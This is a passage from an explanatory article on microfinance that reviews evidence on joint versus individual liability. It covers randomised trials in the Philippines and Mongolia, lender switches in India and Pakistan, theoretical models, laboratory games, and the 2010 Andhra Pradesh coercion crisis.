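Green Bank's second trial tested liability terms in new villages, where neighbours had not already screened the borrowers. As the bank expanded into five provinces between August 2005 and August 2007, it identified 124 suitable communities and randomly assigned 43 to joint liability, 41 to individual liability and 40 to a phased-in version. Under the phased-in version, members guaranteed one another's first loans and became individually liable once they had repaid them. This was meant to keep the neighbours' screening but spare good clients the later pressure of joint liability. Borrowers knew the terms before they joined.

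The bank opened centres in only 68 of the 124 communities. J-PAL gives 68 as the number in the random assignment, which leaves out the 56 the bank did not enter. In some of those, too few women wanted to borrow, and in others officers worried about default or their own safety. The bank entered 27 of the 43 joint liability communities, 23 of the 41 individual liability ones and 18 of the 40 phased-in ones. After adjustment, it was about 17 percentage points less likely to enter a phased-in community than a joint liability one. The 5-point gap between individual and joint liability communities was not statistically significant.

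Officers told the researchers that they did not want to lend without guarantors in certain places. This explanation does not fit the figures well, because the bank was most reluctant to enter the phased-in communities, where members did guarantee one another's first loans. Officers may have disliked an unfamiliar and more complicated product, or the difference may be partly due to chance.

Where the bank did open, default was no higher without joint liability. On average, 6.8% of loans still had an amount overdue 30 days after they ended. This rate was an estimated 1.8 percentage points lower under individual liability, with a 95% interval from 4.5 points lower to 0.9 points higher, and 1.5 points lower under the phased-in version. For repeat loans alone, individual liability appeared to reduce default by 3 points, but Giné and Karlan do not consider this result robust because they had tested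 many others.

These comparisons cover only the centres that opened, which weakens the random assignment. If officers skipped the individual liability villages where they expected trouble, borrowers in the remaining ones would repay better even if the type of liability made no difference. Among the communities the bank entered, 46% of business owners in individual liability villages had said they wanted to borrow, compared with 39% in joint liability villages. This gap hints at such selection, though it too could be due to chance.

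Centres with individual liability here were an estimated 15.5 percentage points more likely to close than those with joint liability. This is the opposite of the Leyte result, but the margin of error is so large that the estimate neither confirms nor refutes that result.

### The officers' 90 minutes

In July 2008, officers in the new areas kept a work diary for a week. They spent 90 minutes more on repayment work at each individual liability centre than at each joint liability centre. The average across all the centres was 108 minutes. The 90-minute estimate is imprecise, since it comes from 44 centres and the interval runs from about 20 to 160 minutes, but the extra time could be substantial. According to the 2009 paper, an officer typically managed 10 to 15 centres. If all of them used individual liability, an extra 90 minutes at each would take 15 to 22 hours a week.

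It is less clear what the officers' extra work involved. In 2009, Giné and Karlan described it as monitoring and enforcement and suggested that it might be why default had not risen. The 2014 article defines repayment work as preparing for meetings, travelling, holding the meetings and handling the money. It records monitoring and enforcement separately, and neither increased significantly. Officers could still have done a good deal of persuading in longer meetings, and an officer who stays until everybody has paid is doing some of the work that group members did under joint liability.

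On Leyte, a similar diary in January 2006 showed no extra work for officers at converted centres. They spent about two minutes less on repayment there, from an average of 156 minutes, with a margin of error of about 25 minutes either way. Losses at these centres were also no larger and total lending was about the same, so Giné and Karlan conclude that conversion did not reduce the bank's profits. In the new areas, they think joint liability was probably more profitable, because the bank opened more centres with it and spent less time on each. The trials therefore give a lender a better reason to remove joint liability from established centres than to open new ones without it.

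### How different the two contracts were

The zero result means less if Green Bank barely enforced joint liability before removing it, and the versions of the paper disagree on whether it did. The 2006 and 2008 papers say the bank enforced the rule, unlike many lenders. The 2009 paper says enforcement was up to the credit officers. The final article omits that remark but confirms that the bank was already giving new loans to women in good standing while other members were in default.

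The joint liability centres on Leyte therefore lacked classic Grameen's strongest penalty, the loss of credit for the whole group. The bank mainly removed the duty to contribute when someone else fell short. That duty was at least partly real, since the researchers made surprise visits and confirmed that it still applied in the unconverted centres. But the trial can't show what would happen if a lender gave up a strictly enforced rule. It also doesn't properly test Besley and Coate's warning that joint liability can make a solvent borrower default, because a woman who repaid only her own loan could often borrow again anyway.

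Borrowers in both kinds of centre also continued to repay in public. After conversion, staff stopped discussing defaulters at the meeting, but everyone could still see who had paid, so defaulting could still damage a borrower's reputation. The trials compared group lending with and without a guarantee, and did not test loans that borrowers repay alone at a bank counter.

Credit officers may have made up for some of the lost pressure even where their hours did not change. They earned a bonus for high repayment, and on Leyte they took over some of the expulsions that members used to carry out. A lender that gave its staff weaker incentives, or did not assess each borrower's cash flow beforehand, might get a worse result from the same change.

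Centre closures may bias the comparison in the other direction. More joint liability centres closed than individual liability centres, and closed centres made no further loans that could go bad. If the weakest centres closed, the remaining joint liability centres would look unusually good, and individual liability would look worse than it was. The size of this bias is unclear because the reasons for the closures are unclear.

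Both trials come from one lender, and not all the evidence from elsewhere agrees. An Indian lender that moved from individual to joint liability saw fewer missed payments, though it changed other terms at the same time. Leyte's borrowers also faced no general crisis during the trial. Giné and Karlan suggest that peer monitoring and pressure may matter only in extreme circumstances, which were too rare in those three years to affect the averages. Joint liability would have been most likely to show an effect in a season bad enough to put many women behind on their payments but mild enough to leave their neighbours with money to spare.

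## Studies from India, Pakistan and Mongolia

Saath, a charity that works in the slums of Ahmedabad, India, stopped making individual loans in November 2007 and began lending only to groups, the reverse of what Green Bank did on Leyte. Its clients missed fewer payments under joint liability. A Pakistani lender made the same switch in 2011 and saw a similar but smaller improvement. In Mongolia, researchers randomly assigned villages to group or individual loans and found no clear difference in default.

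### Saath's switch to joint liability

Saath switched because it was running out of guarantors, as Carpena, Cole and colleagues explain in *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance* (2012). Under the old rules, a member could borrow up to three times her savings if two other savers stood as guarantors. Those two could not borrow until she repaid. By 2007 almost every member was either a borrower or a guarantor, so Saath had almost nobody left to lend to. It replaced the guarantors with groups of three to six people, who signed an agreement to pay one another's debts. Over the next year it gained almost 800 clients.

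Saath let existing individual loans run to their end, so its clients switched to joint loans at different times. Suppose one woman's loan ended in February 2008 and she borrowed again immediately, while another's ran until September. In April, the first had a joint loan and the second still had an individual one. A strike or flood that month would have affected both, so it could not explain why one repaid more reliably. Carpena and colleagues made this comparison month by month for 276 clients who had both kinds of loan. They also compared each client with her own earlier record, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between careful and careless borrowers.

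These clients missed almost 20% of monthly instalments on their individual loans and 0.1% on their joint loans. After adjustment for borrower and month, joint liability reduced missed instalments by an estimated 11.2 percentage points (95% interval about 6 to 16). The paper's summary describes this as "11 percent less likely", which understates the effect, because a fall of 11.2 points from 20% is a relative fall of more than half.

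The 20% figure for savings is also in percentage points. From November 2007 Saath required every member to deposit 100 rupees a month, and clients were 20.5 points less likely to miss a deposit while they had a joint loan. They missed about 39% of deposits under individual loans, so this too is a relative fall of about half. Group members had guaranteed one another's debts but not their savings deposits, so the improvement in savings suggests that something besides the guarantee helped, perhaps the group leader, who collected money from members every month.

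An instalment counted as missed only if the client paid nothing that month. Carpena and colleagues also measured how much payments varied, which would reflect partial payments. That result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

### Other explanations for Saath's result

After the switch to joint liability, the average loan grew from about 10,000 to 18,000 rupees, and the annual interest rate rose from 18% to 24%. Instalments shrank over the life of an individual loan but stayed the same on a joint loan. These changes should have made payments harder, so Carpena and colleagues argue that they probably underestimated the benefit of joint liability. But the prospect of larger loans also gives borrowers more reason to repay, which could explain some of the improvement. Clients whose credit limits rose most did not improve their repayment more than the others, which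 is some evidence against this explanation.

Saath also changed how it collected payments. Its officers used to visit every borrower at home, but now usually visited only the group leader. If a member had not paid, the officer called the group together and collected the money from the others. Carpena and colleagues reasonably regard the leader as a normal part of group lending. But this means they measured the effects of group lending and joint liability together, while the Leyte trial separated them.

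Under group collection, if three women paid a fourth's instalment, Saath's accounts would presumably show that she had paid. So the near-disappearance of missed instalments, though good for Saath, doesn't show that borrowers had less trouble finding the money.

The old loans were not purely individual either, because the guarantors could in principle lose their savings. If this risk led them to choose borrowers carefully or press them to pay, the study understates how much joint liability would improve on a loan with no guarantor. In practice the threat was weak. Carpena and colleagues write in one place that Saath never seized a guarantor's savings and in another that it rarely did. Under the new system, the operations manual told staff to use peer pressure and to make the group settle a persistent defaulter's debt, so the switch was largely from an unenforced guarantee to an enforced one.

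The 276 clients were also an unusual group, because almost 80% of the borrowers who finished an individual loan and could have taken a joint one did not. The study can't show how those who declined would have repaid. On-time repayment by the rest may also matter little to a lender that loses four-fifths of its eligible borrowers, although Saath did recruit new ones. However, the departure of bad payers can't by itself explain the improvement, because the study compares each client with herself.

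A subtler problem is that clients had to finish one loan before starting the next, so anyone who fell behind stayed on an individual loan for longer and added more months of missed payments to the individual-loan side of the comparison. When Carpena and colleagues used only the first twelve months of each loan, the estimates ranged from 7 to 15 points, so this problem explains at most part of the effect. To test whether clients improve with practice, they also looked for an improvement at a false switch date one year earlier and found none.

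Saath's first-time borrowers paid late 49% of the time on individual loans and 2% of the time on joint loans. Carpena and colleagues take this as evidence that the improvement was not just existing clients' enthusiasm for a new system. But a lender whose new clients pay late half the time is doing something badly wrong, and almost any serious attempt at collection might have helped.

### A cleaner switch in Pakistan

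Akhuwat, a much larger lender that began in Lahore in 2001, moved from individual to joint liability in February 2011. *Repaying Microcredit Loans* (Mahmud, 2015) studies this change and avoids some of the problems with the Saath study. Akhuwat also had complaints from guarantors, who could not borrow until the loan they had guaranteed was repaid. It replaced the guarantors with groups of three to six borrowers but kept its other loan terms. Each successive loan was still usually larger than the last. Akhuwat also continued to assess every applicant. It held no regular group meetings because it thought city traders could not spare the time away from their businesses.

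At the 14 branches Mahmud studied, 6,675 clients had an individual loan when Akhuwat announced the change, and 2,029 of them later took a joint loan. They were about 0.6 times as likely to miss a payment under joint liability. This figure is apparently a ratio of odds, which would reduce a 6% rate of missed payments to about 3.7%. First-time borrowers, whom Mahmud compared separately, missed 6% of payments on individual loans and 4% on joint loans. The relative improvement is nearly as large as Saath's, but the absolute improvement is about 2 percentage points, compared with Saath's 11.

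Mahmud counted a payment as missed only if the client was also behind schedule, so clients who skipped a payment after paying in advance were not counted. With Carpena and colleagues' simpler definition, the effect at Akhuwat looked larger, so they may have overestimated the effect at Saath. Joint liability made payments at Akhuwat more punctual, but it could hardly reduce default, which was below 0.2%. Late payments still cost Akhuwat money, because an officer had to find out what had gone wrong.

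As at Saath, a recorded payment doesn't show who provided the money. Any member could take the instalment to the local office, as long as it was the full amount for the group. The sample again consists of people who had finished one loan and chose to take another. Clients paid no better on their second joint loan than on their first, which suggests that experience did not cause the improvement. But the records began too late for Mahmud to check whether clients also improved between one individual loan and the next.

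Mahmud also studied why some groups paid better than others. When Akhuwat announced the change, some clients' loans were about to end, while others had up to 18 months left to find partners. Those with more time were more likely to choose people they already knew and met every week, and later paid more reliably. In a telephone survey of 755 borrowers in 2014, about two-thirds had known all their partners beforehand and met them weekly. Belonging to the same caste made no apparent difference.

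The later version of the study, published online in 2019, treats the time left on the old loan as a matter of chance that gave some clients closer-knit groups. This works only if the extra time did not improve repayment in any other way. But those clients could also see how the first groups fared, and Akhuwat's staff were gaining experience, as Mahmud acknowledges. Closer ties are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation.

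This finding also comes only from comparisons among joint liability groups, so it doesn't show that the guarantee matters most for well-connected borrowers. On Leyte, the guarantee seemed to matter most for women with the fewest connections.

### Group and individual loans in Mongolia

Lenders in Mongolia had mostly made individual loans, partly because they doubted that nomadic people had strong enough ties outside the family for group lending. Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues tested group loans with XacBank, one of the country's main banks, in *Group lending or individual lending?* (2011). In 40 villages, 1,148 fairly poor women signed up in early 2008 without knowing what they would be offered. The researchers then randomly chose 15 villages for group loans, 15 for individual loans and 10 for neither. They interviewed 86% of the women again about 18 months later.

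The women chose their own groups. Each group elected a leader, who collected the payments every month. The group had to save 20% of the amount it wanted to borrow. If it did not repay in full, XacBank would stop lending to everyone in the group. The bank did not require meetings for either kind of loan, though groups typically chose to meet about once a month.

A first individual loan from XacBank averaged $411, compared with $279 for each group member. The bank also took collateral for 91% of individual loans, usually worth nearly as much as the loan. The trial therefore compared a group guarantee backed by savings with an individual loan backed by possessions. It can't show what would happen if a lender removed the group guarantee without replacing it.

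The researchers found no significant difference in default, which the bank defined as being at least 90 days late. But this result is much less precise than Green Bank's, and the trial was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. If a woman with an individual loan had a 5% chance of defaulting, the 95% interval around the 2011 paper's adjusted estimate for all loans would put her chance under a group loan anywhere from about 2.5% to 29%.

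In the same study, women in the group-loan villages were about 10 percentage points more likely to run their own business than women in villages without loans, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. For less educated women, the difference was nearly 30 points. There was no such increase in the individual-loan villages, although businesses that women ran with their husbands became more common where lending had gone on for longer.

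Households in the group-loan villages also consumed about 17% more food, worth roughly $19 a month, including more dairy products, fruit and vegetables. Food consumption did not clearly rise in the individual-loan villages, and household income did not clearly rise in either type of village. It is odd for families to eat better without earning more, but Attanasio and colleagues point out that income is harder to measure than consumption, so the survey may have missed a small increase in income.

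These results don't establish that group loans are better. The researchers compared each set of villages with the villages that had no loans, and one set can show a significant effect when the other doesn't, even if the two types of loan work equally well. The group-loan villages also got more credit. By the follow-up survey, 57% of women there had borrowed, compared with 50% in the individual-loan villages, and lending had been under way for an average of 6.3 months, compared with 4.2.

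Attanasio and colleagues attributed the stronger results to groups helping a woman keep her loan for her business. Relatives may ask for a share of the money, and she can refuse more easily when four or five neighbours could lose their credit if she fails to repay. Women in villages that had had group loans for six months were 8 percentage points less likely to have given money or goods to friends, 14 points less likely to have received help from family, and 6 points less likely to have received it from friends. In the individual-loan villages, women gave and received more the longer lending had gone on.

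However, neither kind of loan had an overall effect on such transfers. The pattern appears only when villages are compared by how long lending had lasted, which the researchers did not randomise. If group loans did reduce transfers, this may also have harmed the borrowers, since a woman who stops helping her relatives may lose their help.

The 2011 paper's title gives both kinds of loan equal prominence, but the subtitle of the 2015 journal article on the trial, *The Impacts of Microfinance*, mentions only joint-liability lending.

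### Joint liability as insurance

Three of the researchers, Attanasio, Augsburg and De Haas, later offered another reason why women might prefer group loans. In *Microcredit contracts, risk diversification and loan take-up* (2016), they treat joint liability as a form of insurance between borrowers and ask whether it makes women more willing to borrow. Most earlier theory had dealt with how joint liability protects the lender.

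In their model, a woman can stick to a safe activity or borrow for a business that usually pays more but may fail. Suppose she and her partner each have a 90% chance of success, independently. Both succeed 81% of the time and both fail 1% of the time, and in those cases joint liability makes no difference. In 9% of cases she succeeds and her partner fails, so joint liability makes her repay her partner's debt. In another 9% she fails and her partner succeeds, and her partner's payment keeps her in good standing with the lender.

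Because these two cases are equally likely, she prefers joint liability if future credit is worth more to her than the cost of covering her partner. If q is the chance of success, K the value of future credit and C the cost of covering the partner, her gain from joint liability is q(1 − q)(K − C). The insurance protects only her access to credit, so she is just as poor under either contract in the season when her business fails.

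The model also assumes that a successful partner always pays. In the earlier two-borrower example, both women would want this insurance before their businesses start. But once one has failed, the other would rather default than repay both joint loans, at 1.11 each, to keep future credit worth 1.8, unless her neighbours can punish her. Borrowers may therefore want this insurance but be unable to rely on it.

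The Mongolian data partly support the insurance idea. Adjusting for differences between households, women were about 13 percentage points more likely to take a loan where XacBank offered joint liability. Before the trial, the researchers had asked each woman planning a business how much it might take in during a very good year and a very bad one. They measured risk in each village by the average gap between the two amounts. A one-standard-deviation increase in risk reduced borrowing by roughly 14 percentage points where XacBank offered individual loans, but by only about 2 points where it offered joint loans.

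The researchers randomised the type of loan but not the villages' level of risk. The riskier villages were further from the provincial centre, and more of their households had recently lost crops, so they may have differed in other ways that affected borrowing. When Attanasio and colleagues looked at loan applications instead of loans received, risk clearly discouraged applications only after they adjusted for expected returns. Group loans were also new to these villages, and their novelty may have made them more attractive.

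If the insurance idea is right, it could help explain why default did not fall. Joint liability may persuade cautious women to try riskier businesses, as some laboratory games suggest, and the extra failures could cancel out the benefit of partners covering for one another. The insurance idea also suggests that some poorer or more cautious borrowers would stop borrowing if lenders offered only individual loans.

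### Why the results differ

| Lender | Direction | Who was studied | Regular meetings | What else changed or differed | Effect of joint liability on repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Bank, Leyte | Joint to individual | Existing and new clients | Weekly | Common funds ended | No clear effect |
| Saath, India | Individual to joint | 276 clients who had both loans | None | Larger loans, higher interest, collection through a leader | 11.2 points fewer missed instalments |
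| Akhuwat, Pakistan | Individual to joint | 2,029 clients who had both loans | None | Guarantors dropped; later loans larger | Missed payments about 0.6 times as likely |
| XacBank, Mongolia | Assigned from the start | Women who had asked for a loan | Not required | Smaller loans; savings instead of possessions as security | No clear effect, but imprecise |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Saath and Akhuwat saw fewer missed instalments with joint liability, while the main results from Leyte and Mongolia concern debts still unpaid at or after the due date. A borrower can pay late several times without defaulting. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Green Bank's clients also missed weekly payments about as often with joint liability as without it.

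The direction of the switch matters less than it might seem. Borrowers on Leyte could have kept the habits they formed under joint liability after it ended, but default was no higher in the new centres that Green Bank opened without joint liability.

Meetings may be more important. Green Bank's clients paid in front of their neighbours every week whatever their contract, so the guarantee may have added little. At Saath and Akhuwat, only the officer and perhaps a guarantor had to know that an individual borrower had missed a payment. Mahmud suggests that joint liability could be a cheap substitute for meetings. The Mongolian trial seems to count against this, since it had no compulsory meetings and still found no difference in repayment between joint-liability and individual loans. But its estimate was imprecise, and the collateral behind XacBank's individual loans gave those borrowers another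 reason to repay.

The lenders also put very different amounts of effort into collecting individual loans. Green Bank checked each borrower's cash flow and paid its officers a bonus for high repayment. Saath paid its officers a fixed salary and rarely used the guarantees it held. Saath had the most room for improvement and improved the most. Akhuwat followed up every missed payment even before the switch, and it improved by far fewer percentage points.

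Joint liability doesn't guarantee good collection either. *Vulnerability of Microfinance to Strategic Default and Covariate Shocks*, a study of 2,945 borrowing households in Pakistan, describes a lender that had frequent defaults under joint liability. In early 2005 the lender adopted a new system that strictly punished late payment, and defaults fell almost to zero.

The borrowers differed too. The Mongolian trial included only women, while Saath and Akhuwat also lent to many men. At Saath, men had missed 23% of payments on individual loans and women 16%, and men's repayment improved more under joint liability.

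The pattern may instead come from the research methods. The randomised trials found no clear effect on repayment, while both studies that found an improvement followed people who had finished one loan and chosen to take another. Bias from that choice could plausibly explain a difference as small as Akhuwat's, but it is less likely to explain all of Saath's, where missed payments almost vanished.

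Joint liability probably makes payments more punctual when a lender does little else to collect them, and adds much less when borrowers already face public meetings, collateral or a persistent loan officer. To test this, a lender would have to assign some borrowers both the joint guarantee and the meetings, some only one, and some neither. Carpena and colleagues proposed a similar trial in 2012, with group lending without joint liability as one of the options. No lender seems to have run one since, and no randomised comparison of repayment on real joint and individual loans appears to have come out between 2024 and 2026.

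## What peer pressure does with and without shared liability

When a lender ends joint liability, a borrower's neighbours have one less reason to press her to repay. But she may still have to pay in front of them, and the bank worker may still keep them waiting until she does. A friend may also lend her the instalment without being obliged to. The contract alone therefore doesn't show how much pressure she is under or how much help she can expect.

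### Friends who cover for each other anyway

According to *Group Lending Without Joint Liability* (de Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak, 2013), borrowers who value their friendship enough will guarantee each other's loans even if the lender doesn't ask them to. The paper calls this implicit joint liability. It could explain why repayment held up on Leyte, and it can work better than a formal guarantee.

To see why, add a third outcome to the earlier example of two borrowers. Each woman's business now fails 10% of the time, does moderately well 30% of the time and does very well 60% of the time. After a moderate success, she can repay only her own loan, not her partner's. If the women have individual loans and never help each other, each repays 90% of the time.

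Under joint liability, a woman who has done very well repays her failed partner's loan as well as her own, but one who has done only moderately well can't afford both, so she keeps her money and repays neither, as Besley and Coate warned. Both women succeed 81% of the time, and one fails while the other does very well 12% of the time, so the bank recovers 93% of loans.

Now suppose the two women have individual loans but cover for each other whenever they can. The moderately successful woman repays her own loan and stays in good standing, even though she can't cover her partner's. Repayment rises to 96%.

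This arrangement requires a stronger friendship than joint liability does. A woman with an individual loan gains nothing from the bank by paying her partner's debt, so the friendship has to be worth at least as much to her as the payment. That payment is about 1.15 if the lender again needs 1.1 per loan to break even. Under joint liability, paying also saves her own access to credit. If that access is worth 1.8, as before, the friendship only has to be worth 0.57.

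| Value of the friendship to each woman | Best contract for borrowers | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | Individual loans, no mutual help | 90% |
| 0.57 to 1.15 | Joint liability | 93% |
| Above 1.15 | Individual loans, with friends covering for each other | 96% |

The ranking depends on how often a woman earns enough to repay one loan but not two. If that were twice as common as earning enough for two, rather than half as common, joint liability would recover at most 87%, less than individual loans with no mutual help. If every successful woman could repay both loans, joint liability would do as well as voluntary help and would need less friendship to sustain.

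The help is voluntary only in the sense that the lender doesn't require it. In the model, a woman pays for her partner because the partner would otherwise end the friendship. The women therefore still face peer pressure, but it comes from what they owe each other as friends. The model also assumes that each woman knows what the other has earned and that the threat alone is enough to secure the help, so no friendship in the model ends over a loan.

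De Quidt and colleagues also simulated groups of five, using estimates of business returns from Sri Lanka and of lenders' costs from around the world. In one version, when a friendship was worth a tenth of the loan, borrowers were 32% worse off with voluntary help than with joint liability. The two were about equal when a friendship was worth a quarter of the loan, and joint liability was 5% worse when a friendship was worth half the loan.

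In the simulations, the interest rate under joint liability stayed near 11% however close the borrowers were, while the rate with voluntary help ranged from 10% to 21%. A lender that doesn't know how close its borrowers are therefore risks more by relying on their friendship than by requiring joint liability. But nobody had measured the value of these friendships in money, so the simulations can't show which contract suits actual borrowers.

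### How meetings could create friendships

In the theory, the first benefit of group meetings is that they save staff time. Suppose a loan officer spends four minutes reaching and opening a meeting and one minute on each borrower. Seeing two women separately takes ten minutes, but seeing them together takes six. The lender can then charge less, which also makes it cheaper for one woman to cover the other's repayment. Each borrower gives up some time, though, because she has to sit through the other's business with the officer.

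That wasted time can give borrowers a reason to become friends. A woman might not think a stranger worth the effort of getting to know, but if they have to spend an hour together every week, she may as well make it pleasant. Friends can also help each other repay. In the model, longer meetings can therefore leave borrowers better off if company makes the meetings much less tedious. Otherwise, the extra staff time just raises the interest rate.

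Feigenberg, Field and Pande (2013), in *The Economic Returns to Social Interaction*, tested whether meetings have this effect. In 2006, they and Village Financial Services, an Indian microlender, recruited 100 groups of first-time borrowers from poor neighbourhoods of Kolkata. The groups usually had ten members, all women. About 63% of the members already knew one another when the groups formed, but mostly as neighbours, and only 7% described another member as a friend.

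Each woman received an individual-liability loan of 4,000 rupees, about $100. The researchers randomly assigned 30 groups to meet weekly, with each woman repaying 100 rupees at a time, and 38 groups to meet monthly, with each repaying 400. At a typical meeting, which lasted 18 minutes, the women took an oath to repay regularly and then chatted while they waited to pay. The oath encouraged them to feel responsible as a group, even though each was liable only for her own loan.

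More than a year after these loans had ended, the researchers visited the women at home. Pairs from the monthly groups had met an average of 5.5 times in the past 30 days outside repayment meetings, and pairs from the weekly groups had met 37% more often. Of the weekly pairs, 22% had celebrated together at the last Durga Puja, the main Bengali festival, compared with 15% of the monthly pairs. The lender had since cut groups from ten members to five, so most of these pairs no longer shared a loan group and were seeing each other by choice.

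The researchers then used a lottery to test whether the women were also more willing to share risks. Each woman was entered in a draw with ten strangers for shopping vouchers worth 200 rupees, and could give free tickets to members of her first group. Giving away one ticket cut her own chance of winning from 9% to 8% but raised the pair's combined chance to 17%, so it made sense if she expected the other woman to share the prize. Women from the weekly groups were about 32% more likely than those from the monthly groups to give a ticket when the prize was four small vouchers, which are easy to split. When it was a single voucher, they were only 16% more likely, a difference that was not statistically significant. Feigenberg and colleagues infer that the weekly women expected to share winnings and were not simply more generous. This evidence is suggestive, but the single-voucher estimate is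 too imprecise to show that there was no effect.

The repayment result came from the women's second loans, for which everyone met and paid every two weeks. Women who had met weekly during their first loan were 5.2 percentage points less likely to default on the second, which implies a default rate of under 3%, compared with about 8% for the others. Default meant still owing money 44 weeks after the loan was due, so the gap reflects more than a few late payments. Both groups met equally often during the second loan, so more frequent public exposure during that loan could not have caused the gap.

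Weekly payments might have taught the women better habits regardless of who was watching, so the researchers had assigned the remaining 32 groups to meet weekly but pay monthly. About half of those groups met less often than assigned, because loan officers saw little point in meeting without collecting money. Officers cancelled more of these meetings when heavy monsoon rain fell early in the loan, and the researchers used that rain to estimate the effect of meeting itself, assuming that a few wet days in the first loan did not otherwise affect repayment of the second. The estimated fall in default was at least as large as before. The women did not take the oath at the extra meetings, so the oath probably doesn't explain the fall.

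This is the best evidence that repayment can depend on relationships formed at meetings rather than on shared debt. The main comparison covered only 68 groups, made up of new clients who mostly did not know one another well. Feigenberg and colleagues couldn't tell why the friendships reduced default. The women may have helped one another more, known more about one another's troubles, or become more afraid of losing face. Since every loan had individual liability, the experiment doesn't show whether a formal guarantee would have improved repayment further.

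### When a partner's guarantee encourages risk

Stiglitz expected joint liability to make borrowers choose safer projects, but a borrower may also take bigger risks if she knows that someone else will repay her loan when a project fails. Lenders rarely see what their clients do with a loan, so economists studied this problem with games played for money.

*Microfinance Games* (Giné, Jakiela and colleagues, 2010) reports on 321 games played by 493 small traders and their employees in a laboratory set up in a large market in Lima, Peru. Only 6% of those surveyed had ever had a joint liability loan. In each round, a player borrowed 100 points and chose between a safe project that always returned 200 and a risky one that returned 600 half the time and nothing otherwise. The risky project returned more on average, but a player whose project failed could not repay the loan. Under joint liability,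 a successful player automatically repaid a failed partner's debt.

Players took fewer risks when default shut them out of the rest of the game. Under individual liability, this threat cut the share of risky choices from 61% to 34% and raised repayment from 68% to 82%. The table shows the effect of adding joint liability while keeping the threat.

| Contract, with defaulters excluded from later rounds | Risky choices | Loans repaid |
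|---|---|---|
| Individual liability | 34% | 82% |
| Joint liability with an anonymous partner | 49% | 94% |
| Same, but players see the partner's choice after each round | 47% | 95% |
| Partners sit together and can talk | 58% | 91% |
| Players also choose their partners | 53% | 94% |

Joint liability increased both risk-taking and repayment. When a player's gamble failed, their partner had to repay the loan, so the lender lost money only if both failed.

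That cost could also lead cautious players to gamble. If both partners choose the safe project, each is certain to keep 100 points after repaying her loan. If one partner gambles, the other must repay the gambler's 100-point loan half the time, which leaves her with nothing. Her average falls to 50 points, and she loses the certainty that made the safe project attractive. If she gambles too, her average is 225. The most cautious players were about 5 percentage points more likely to take the risky project when matched with a bolder partner.

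Players who could discuss their plans took more risks and repaid slightly less, even when default excluded them from later rounds. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Stiglitz's account. Letting players choose their partners partly reversed the effect. Cautious players tended to find one another, as Ghatak's theory of peer screening predicts, and pairs in which both players were among the most cautious rose from 3.6% to 5.6% of all pairs. In the games with exclusion, choosing partners lowered the share of risky choices by about 3 to 6 percentage points compared with letting randomly matched partners talk.

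Fischer (2010), in *Contract Structure, Risk Sharing, and Investment Choice*, ran similar games in Chennai with 256 clients of an Indian microlender, who could win up to a week's income. Players chose among eight projects, ranging from one with no risk and an expected profit of 40 rupees to the riskiest, with an expected profit of 120 rupees. Only the four riskiest could leave a player unable to repay. Partners could always talk, and in most versions they could also give each other money after seeing how their projects had turned out. In some games, Fischer put a screen between partners so that neither could see what the other had chosen or earned.

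Joint liability increased risk-taking when a screen kept partners from seeing everything. The bolder players, about 30% of all players, moved to riskier projects with an expected profit of 64.7 rupees, compared with 51.3 under individual liability. They relied on their partners to rescue them, but the money they gave after a success did not rise with the risk they had imposed. When partners could see everything, this free-riding disappeared and joint liability had no clear effect on risk.

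Fischer also let players veto each other's projects, which forced the partner to take the riskless project instead. With the screen up, this cut the bolder players' expected profit by about 22% compared with ordinary joint liability. On average, players took less risk than in games where each woman was entirely on her own. A guarantor has good reason to veto even a promising project, since she must pay if it fails but has no right to a share if it succeeds. In the published article (2013), Fischer suggests this kind of caution may be one reason few businesses funded by microfinance grow.

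A contract that required partners to split all their income equally avoided both problems. Partners took somewhat more risk than under individual liability, and none defaulted, because they almost always made sure that one partner's safe income could cover the other's loss. Such a contract would be harder to run outside the laboratory, where a woman could hide her income or leave the work to her partner.

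Giving partners more information had opposite effects in the two games. In Lima, partners took more risks when they could talk, while in Chennai, they took fewer when they could see each other's choices. One possible reason is that the Chennai players could reward and help each other with voluntary payments and had a 75% chance of playing another round together, whereas the Lima game had no such payments. In both games, players who had the money had to repay, so the results show how a guarantee can change the risks people take, but not whether peer pressure makes an unwilling borrower pay.

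### Coercion in Bangladesh and Andhra Pradesh

Outside the laboratory, peer pressure could do serious harm. *Disciplining or protecting the poor* (Montgomery, 1996) used case studies from Bangladesh and Sri Lanka to describe the social costs of pressure to repay in group lending. It argued that these costs were unnecessary and that lenders could protect poor borrowers with flexible repayment schedules and access to savings. Grameen's redesign a few years later offered both, although its staff often resisted using them.

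In the Bangladeshi village that Rahman studied, both bank workers and fellow members pressed borrowers to pay on time. Many women gained from their loans, but others became trapped in the system. Joint liability does not necessarily explain the pressure. A bank worker who threatens a borrower may simply want to meet his collection target, while neighbours who threaten her may be protecting their own loans or may be tired of waiting for the meeting to end.

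The BRAC borrowers who tore down a member's house probably acted partly because the group shared an interest in her debt, but we can't tell from the incident what would have happened to her under individual liability. Lenders could also pressure the people around a borrower without joint liability, since ASA's staff pursued relatives after ASA had dropped borrower groups.

The largest crisis over coercion came in 2010 in Andhra Pradesh, the southern state at the centre of India's microfinance industry. Commercial lenders there had grown very quickly using groups modelled on Grameen's, usually with joint liability, and many women had borrowed from several lenders at once. The biggest lender, SKS Microfinance, went public that summer. By autumn, newspapers and officials were linking dozens of suicides to microfinance debts. In October the state government issued an emergency law that required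 lenders to register, replaced weekly instalments with monthly ones and set penalties for coercion. Politicians urged borrowers not to pay, and repayment in the state almost stopped.

The Associated Press reported in 2012 that investigators hired by SKS had linked its employees to at least seven of the deaths. By that account, staff had harassed borrowers, organised sit-ins outside their homes and incited other borrowers to humiliate them. SKS had publicly denied blame. If the account is right, staff were using the group to collect debts, and neighbours were not acting entirely on their own. Joint liability would have made that easier because each neighbour had a stake in the debt. But large debts to several lenders and pressure on staff to collect could have led to abuse even without joint liability.

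In *Group Lending, Joint Liability, and Social Capital* (2016), Haldar and Stiglitz argue that Grameen's success had depended on trust it built slowly, and that India's commercial lenders copied its contract but grew too fast to build the same trust. In their view, peer pressure could enforce repayment for a while, but it was a poor substitute for relationships and failed in the crisis. This emphasis differs considerably from that of Stiglitz's 1990 paper on peer monitoring.

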